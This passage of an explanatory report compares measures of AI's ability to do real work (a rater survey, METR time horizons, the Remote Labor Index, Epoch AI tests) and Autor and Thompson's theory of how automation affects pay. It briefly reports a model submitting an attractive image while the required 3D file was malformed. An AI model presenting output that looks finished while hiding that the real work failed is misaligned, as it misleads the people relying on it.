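The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then graded five models' answers by how a manager would judge them. Scores of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and 4 to 6 meant it needed editing. An answer usable without edits scored 7 if it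 was minimally sufficient, 8 if it matched an average worker's, and 9 if it was better than that.

The researchers did not tell raters that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, repetitive scores, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

### What the raters accepted

In the July version, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient. The fitted curves give these success rates for all 41 models together:

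| Time the task takes a person | Minimally sufficient or better | Average worker's quality or better | Better than an average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 24 hours | 54% | 44% | 23% |
| All tasks | 60% | 50% | 27% |

The slope β is −0.27 for minimally sufficient work, so making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate only to 53%. The March version had a slightly steeper slope, −0.31.

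Success also varied by occupation, from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair in the July data. The second figure covers only the written work in those jobs, not physical repairs. Longer tasks had significantly lower success rates in half of the 22 groups of occupations, but results for single groups are unstable. For personal care and service, the slope relating success to task length was −0.93 in March and −0.39 in July.

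Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, which is the main evidence for a rising tide. According to the July version, frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In March, Mertens and colleagues had reported a rise from about 50% to 65% over the same period for tasks of three to four hours.

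### The projection for 2029

The March version projected that, if that pace continued, AI would complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2029, with a success rate of 80% to 95%. The July version projected 88% to 97% by 2030, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's.

Both projections assume that the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate. In the July data, δ is 0.411, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 for each year of newer models. At that rate, going from 60% to 80% takes about two and a half years, but going from 95% to 99% takes four. A 95% success rate may be fine for first drafts of advertisements, but for drug doses or payroll, someone still has to find the one result in twenty that is wrong.

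Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because compute, chips and algorithms may all improve more slowly in future. That label now looks too confident, because none of the 41 models came out after August 2025 and several measures of capability have risen faster since then.

### What a passing score leaves out

Every scenario came with all the information needed to answer it. In a firm, a training specialist would first have to find out the budget and which managers would cooperate, and a model might not have access to that information. Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit* that the success rates do not measure the share of tasks firms can or should automate today.

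The models also gave a single written answer, without opening files or asking questions. One four-hour scenario asks for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but a model could only describe the slides in up to 700 words, which is easier than producing a file that a manager could show to customers.

Raters judged whether an answer looked "usable without edits", but they did not try using it, for example by sending the bill to the table or running the leadership programme. A blog critique of the March version, *Rising Tides*, argues that a minimally sufficient legal brief or engineering calculation is not ready to use if someone has to verify all of it, because the checking could cancel out the time saved. It also points out that Prolific advertises to AI developers, so many raters probably guessed that they were grading AI. That could have made them stricter or more lenient, and there is no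 way to tell which from the survey.

### METR's steeper curve

METR also relates success to task length, but it tests agents that use tools and work through many steps. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, and a program scores the agents' results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

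METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. The trend is now hard to track. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its collection had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

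When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, they found a slope of −1.08. With that slope, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to 34%, compared with 53% in their own survey. They tested several possible reasons for the difference:

- METR's collection includes tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always get right. Leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only to −0.99.
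- Mixing strong and weak models could flatten a curve, but the curves for individual models in the survey were also much flatter than METR's.
- Raters guessed how long tasks would take, whereas METR timed people. Random errors would flatten the curve, but to explain the whole difference the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

The choice of tasks is a better explanation. METR excludes long tasks that can easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. The γ in the slope formula is large for such tasks. By contrast, a leadership programme takes a week mainly because there is a lot to plan and write, and a weak section on mentoring does not ruin the budget.

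GPT-5's check may have flattened the curve further. It removed any scenario that a language model could not complete with text alone or that lacked necessary information. Long tasks often need files, colleagues and several rounds of revision, so the check probably removed more of the difficulty from long tasks than from short ones.

Grading also matters, because one bug can make a program fail an automatic test, while a rater can accept a plan with a poor paragraph. *Rising Tides* suggests that raters may have been more generous with longer tasks. This is plausible, because 700 words on a week's work is closer to an outline and leaves out details where the full version would contain mistakes. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would have the opposite effect, hurting performance on long tasks and so making the curve steeper. Both effects may be present, and only a test with full-length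 work could show which is larger.

METR's results do not transfer easily to office work. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on harder work than either of these. It consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

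In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, at high effort. This record comes from one model; Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

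*New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's April announcement of the survey, said the finding that AI failed at more than 95% of freelance projects seemed at odds with forecasts of very rapid progress. Seven months later, the best model failed at 59%.

Some of the increase came from a better setup. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The scores therefore don't measure progress in the models alone. They are still relevant to employers, who can use the same kinds of tools, and even $150 is a quarter of the average project's price.

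Pass rates on the index also depend on who does the grading. The center built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model itself was malformed, and evaluators could see this only by opening the project file. Raters in the FutureTech survey saw only a page of text, so they had no comparable way to check for hidden flaws.

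The index supports FutureTech on one point. Models were no less successful on projects that had taken the professional longer, and if anything were slightly more successful. Because these projects were demanding and involved files and software, this result makes it less likely that the survey's flat curve comes only from easy scenarios or lenient raters. But the three models compared passed only 15 to 38 projects each, too few to rule out a modest slope.

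### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks.

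*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in November, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

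Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November, if the marks from the two rounds are comparable. An employer who wants help with a draft would see that as progress, but one who wants to hand over a whole task would see no change in this test. The number of tasks that pass can stay at zero while the marks rise, then jump when several tasks reach the pass mark at about the same time. The test has too few tasks, all from one research organisation, to show how common such jumps would be elsewhere.

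The different standards also explain much of the gap between these results and the survey's. A minimally sufficient page of text is much easier to produce than a finished article that Epoch would publish.

### Does "gradual" still fit?

Progress can be fast even when the curve is flat. The slope β describes how much success differs between short and long tasks at one moment, while δ determines how quickly success at a given task changes over time. On the freelance projects, success hardly depends on length, as in a rising tide, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

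The doubling time of the task length that AI can handle is misleading for the same reason. In the formula it equals:

doubling time = −β × log₁₀(2) / δ

Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months in July (3.8 months in March), compared with METR's original seven months. Their doubling time is short largely because their slope is flat. With METR's slope of −1.08, the same yearly improvement in success would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

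Turning the formula around gives the yearly improvement that each trend implies, on the assumption that METR's slope stays at −1.08:

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth in the odds of success | Time to go from 10% to 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech survey, July version | 2024 to 2025 | 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| METR, doubling every seven months | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.7-fold | 8 years |
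| METR, doubling every three months | Early 2025 to early 2026 | 3.7-fold | 3.4 years |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | October 2025 to November 2026 | 25-fold | 1.4 years |

The first two rows are close, so over the longer period METR's "wave" was only slightly faster than FutureTech's "tide". The larger difference is between older and newer measurements. The last row somewhat exaggerates that difference, because it follows a single record-holder instead of a group of frontier models, and because the agents' equipment improved along with the models. Odds also multiply easily when they start very low. But they rose almost fourfold between July and November, when the score was already well above zero.

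"Gradual" therefore fairly describes how models released up to August 2025 improved at answering self-contained written questions, but not what agents have since done with freelance projects. Mertens and colleagues infer from the slow rise that workers and governments have several years to prepare, but that inference depends on the pace they measured. Nobody has repeated the survey with the models and tools of late 2026.

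A slow rise in the average success rate can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a new model always succeeds at a few of the tasks GPT-5 always failed, the average rises by a few points, but for a programmer working on one of those tasks, AI goes from useless to dependable in a single release. The FutureTech survey cannot detect such changes, because each model answered a scenario only once and one person graded the answer. A 60% success rate could mean that AI succeeds at every task 60% of the time, or that it always succeeds at 60% of tasks and never at the others.

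## What does this research imply for jobs and wages?

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks a machine takes over. When machines take the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Pay falls when machines take the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job. How often AI succeeds at a task therefore does not determine what happens to the pay of the people who used to do it.

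### Taxi drivers and proofreaders

Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of their city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, and most adults can do the driving that remains. Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers".

By contrast, Thompson and Saccocio report that proofreaders' wages rose. In 1977, proofreaders' tasks included placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board. Software took over much of the routine checking, and the remaining work, such as applying the rules of grammar and composition, required more expertise.

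They give no amounts for either occupation. Besides the change in navigation, ride-hailing apps let people drive for money without the licences that had limited the number of taxis in many cities, which would also have pushed taxi drivers' pay down.

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks by difficulty. Workers can do only tasks at or below their own skill level, and must do every task in the job that machines don't do. Automation takes over the easier tasks first, which makes workers more productive and raises their pay. Steady technical progress can therefore raise an occupation's pay for years, but once machines can do the hardest task in the job, anyone can enter and pay drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work.

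The model does not match the data perfectly, because in the model only the hardest remaining task keeps people out of a job, while Autor and Thompson measure the average expertise of all the job's tasks. Removing a proofreader's simplest task raises that average without disqualifying anyone who could already do the rest. If proofreading jobs become scarcer, the reason may instead be that each proofreader gets through more text and publishers don't need more proofreading. The model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to lower costs, but Autor and Thompson accept it in a footnote as a plausible alternative.

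### Measuring expertise by rare words

To measure expertise, Autor and Thompson score the words in official task descriptions. Specialists tend to use words that are rare in ordinary writing and confined to a few subjects, such as "elasticity" in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare but occurs in writing on many subjects, so it is weaker evidence of expertise. The score for a word is:

expertise = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀(U) + 4)

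U is how often the word appears per million words of school and college reading, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" has a U of about 126 and scores 39, while "luminance" has a U of about 0.11 and scores 69.5. A task's score is the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. Autor and Thompson then express occupations' scores in standard deviations from the 1980 average.

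The method can score a task too high when its description uses a simple but fairly rare word such as "mop", so the researchers corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words that most nine-year-olds know. Managers' tasks still score too low because their descriptions use vague, common words such as "prepare plans".

Even so, the scores predict pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. Adjusting for education and broad type of occupation reduces these differences to 7% and 13%. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay for general readers, wrongly presents a range of 16% to 31% as adjusted for these factors.

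To find out which tasks had changed, they compared the Department of Labor's 1977 dictionary of occupations with the 2018 version of O\*NET. Software converted each description into 1,536 numbers, so that tasks with similar meanings had similar numbers. A 1977 task counted as surviving if the same occupation had a close enough match in 2018. File clerks, for example, lost the job of punching data onto cards and gained the job of entering it into computers. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, meaning that workers followed explicit rules, compared with a sixth of the new ones.

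### Pay and employment from 1980 to 2018

Autor and Thompson matched these changes to pay and employment in 303 American occupations and fitted this regression:

change in log pay = α + β₁ × change in expertise + β₂ × change in number of tasks + occupation group effect

They fitted the same formula to employment. The estimates imply these effects over a decade:

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
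|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Pay and employment both rise when there are more tasks, because there is more work to do. When tasks become more demanding, pay rises but employment falls, as the theory predicts. A study that only counted the tasks a computer could do would miss this second effect.

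However, changes in expertise alone explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2% of those in employment growth. They help explain what happened on average but are a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a particular job.

The paper's main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking. After inflation, accounting clerks' hourly pay rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose by 175%.

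Average pay rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so relative to other workers, accounting clerks gained only about a tenth and inventory clerks lost nearly a third. Online shopping created many warehouse jobs, so easier entry cannot be the only reason there are more inventory clerks.

To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. The calculated changes predicted later pay well, but they predicted employment only after four occupations with very steep job losses, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, were left out. Typists, bank tellers and mail carriers also had to be excluded because all their tasks were routine, so there were no remaining tasks from which to calculate expertise. The theory therefore works better when automation leaves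 people a substantial part of the job than when it takes over nearly all of it.

### The same job, different effects

AI can affect people in the same profession differently. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson expect senior programmers to gain because AI takes over their simpler work, such as routine debugging, and leaves them more time for design. For junior programmers, the basic coding that AI can do is the expert part of the job, so the essay's theory predicts lower starting pay. There may also be more jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills.

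In medicine, the researchers expect AI to weaken doctors' near-monopoly on diagnosis and let nurse practitioners do more, if the rules allow it. Doctors' pay might fall while nurse practitioners' pay rises and rural patients get better care.

The prediction for programmers assumes that companies still need people for the tasks AI doesn't do. If one senior programmer with AI can do the work of a whole team, a company may hire fewer juniors even though the job has become easier to enter.

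### How the 23% entered economic forecasts

One of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on the economy uses FutureTech's estimate that 23% of vision work was worth automating. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving in that share.

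*contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out where the share came from. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumed that 23% of those would be worth automating. Together with the cost saving that his result implies, the calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is less than 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the first draft's slightly higher figure of 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Success in harder tasks depends more on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. The estimate had barely changed by the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2025.

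The result is proportional to each of the three inputs. The table varies the share worth automating, using figures from FutureTech's vision studies, and keeps the cost saving at 14.4%. The last column raises exposure from 20% to 42%, the share of jobs that Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts as exposed.

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Ten-year gain, 20% exposed | Ten-year gain, 42% exposed |
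|---|---|---|
| 11% (single firms, with partial automation) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 23% (the original estimate) | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 49% (free data and computing, small team) | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 88% (one system per task for the whole economy) | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 6.0% |

Replacing the 23% with 100% raises the gain more than fourfold, and also using the higher exposure figure raises it about ninefold in total. The largest figure is close to Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% increase in world GDP over ten years, which Walsh cites in *A new look at the economics of AI*. The comparison is rough because GDP can also grow through extra investment, and Penn Wharton counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

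### Why a vision figure is a poor guide to language models

The 23% estimate is based on the assumption that each firm builds its own vision system, but a firm that buys a language model by the token doesn't have to build its own. Language models also do different work, so a share calculated for checking flour or reading X-rays is not evidence about the share for drafting contracts.

The timing is also a problem, because Acemoglu's forecast covers a decade while the 23% reflects costs at the start of that decade. Svanberg and colleagues expected the share to grow as systems became cheaper.

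The 23% figure could be too high or too low, though cheap access to general-purpose models makes it more likely to be too low. Firms still have last-mile costs, and FutureTech's later estimate for single firms was lower than 23%, so the right figure for language models isn't necessarily close to 100%.

Even with a better estimate of the share, the forecast would leave out much of what AI might do. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that it excludes the most important channels, and the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, not new products or faster scientific research. FutureTech's own study of AI in research projected a much larger gain, although on generous assumptions, so the size of a forecast depends heavily on whether it includes research.

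### What the 2026 figures show

According to Lorica, Thompson expects AI to change most occupations gradually, with adoption lagging behind what the models can do. The economic data from 2026 so far fit that expectation, but none of them isolates AI's effect.

**Productivity.** Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so there is no sign of a sudden AI boom. But Acemoglu's forecast implies an extra 0.07% a year, and one four times as large implies less than 0.3%. Ordinary fluctuations would hide either, so the figure can't be used to decide between them. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, by Krass, describes a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said that AI had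 not affected employment or productivity at their organisations. Executives would probably notice large changes, though they may miss small ones.

Labour's share of gross domestic income, measured as employee pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the same quarter, the International Business Times reported in December. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929. In Lashkari and colleagues' model, labour's share also falls at first as firms automate. But the share would also fall if chip makers and other companies earned unusually large profits without replacing any workers. A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay, either. If national income grows from 100 to 110 while labour's share drops from 52% to 49.6%, workers' total income still rises by about 5%.

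**Call centres.** Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended more than a decade of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It has been slow, at about 2% a year, and uneven. Contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the global decline, since companies also move or reorganise call centres for other reasons.

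The call centre figures are a difficult case for the theory of expertise. AI tools help new agents reach the standard of experienced ones sooner, so the theory predicts more jobs at lower pay, but the number of jobs has fallen worldwide. One explanation is that AI now handles whole calls and not just the hard parts. Autor and Thompson compare customer service to chess, in which teams of people and computers briefly beat computers alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

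**Software.** Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Both figures could be right if, for example, writing code is 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would let a team release only 30% more software, because the remaining work, such as testing and deciding what to build, would take as long as before.

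This is the most direct evidence of the four because it measures AI's effect on a particular activity. But counting releases misses improvements in their quality, and companies may reorganise the slower steps later. The evidence also does not show whether companies will need fewer programmers.

### Advice, and the case for faster change

In their November 2026 commentary, Thompson and Saccocio advise business leaders to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction, rather than by demonstrations. Policymakers should track AI's cost and reliability as well as its capabilities. Workers and employers should ask which part of a job AI takes over, because that determines whether the remaining work gains or loses value.

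Thompson's advice to employers in the MIT Sloan article depends on whether automation raises or lowers a job's pay. If it raises pay but reduces the number of people a firm needs, the firm can often shrink by not replacing those who leave. If it makes a job less specialised and lowers its pay, the adjustment is harder because morale suffers and recruitment becomes more difficult. Autor and Thompson warn governments that retraining everyone whose job is exposed to AI would include people whose pay is likely to rise if they stay. They also expect that if AI removes the simple work on which beginners learn, other supervised training, like medical residencies, will have to replace it.

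All this advice is easier to follow if change is slow, but there are good reasons to think it may not be. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year, the firm needs almost three and a half years to cut its workforce by 30% without dismissals. In about a third of that time, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose from almost nothing to two fifths, a much faster change than FutureTech's survey of older models found.

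Falling costs could also speed up adoption. FutureTech's argument for slow change relies heavily on the expense of fitting AI into each business, but much of that expense is for writing software, connecting databases and testing results, which AI agents increasingly do. If agents make this work cheap, the cost of adopting AI could fall at many firms at once, along with the price of running it. Autor and Thompson's model also allows for sudden losses, since an occupation's pay falls sharply when machines take over its last expert task.

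The 2026 figures only partly answer this argument. They show that change had been slow up to the autumn, but firms need time to act on a new capability, so employment data mostly reflect older models. The call centre and software results are better evidence that obstacles outside the technology slow its effects, though neither shows that those obstacles will last.

Over a longer period, new kinds of work may replace the work that AI automates. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that such work helps offset automation partly because it creates new expertise that employers pay extra for. But the new jobs often go to different people. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. Gains can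 also be slow to reach workers. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. They fear that a steep fall in labour's share of income could destabilise democracies well before AI can do all human work. As a hedge, they propose "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a meaningful stake in productive assets from birth. People would receive part of the income from automation even if their own work lost value, slowly or quickly.
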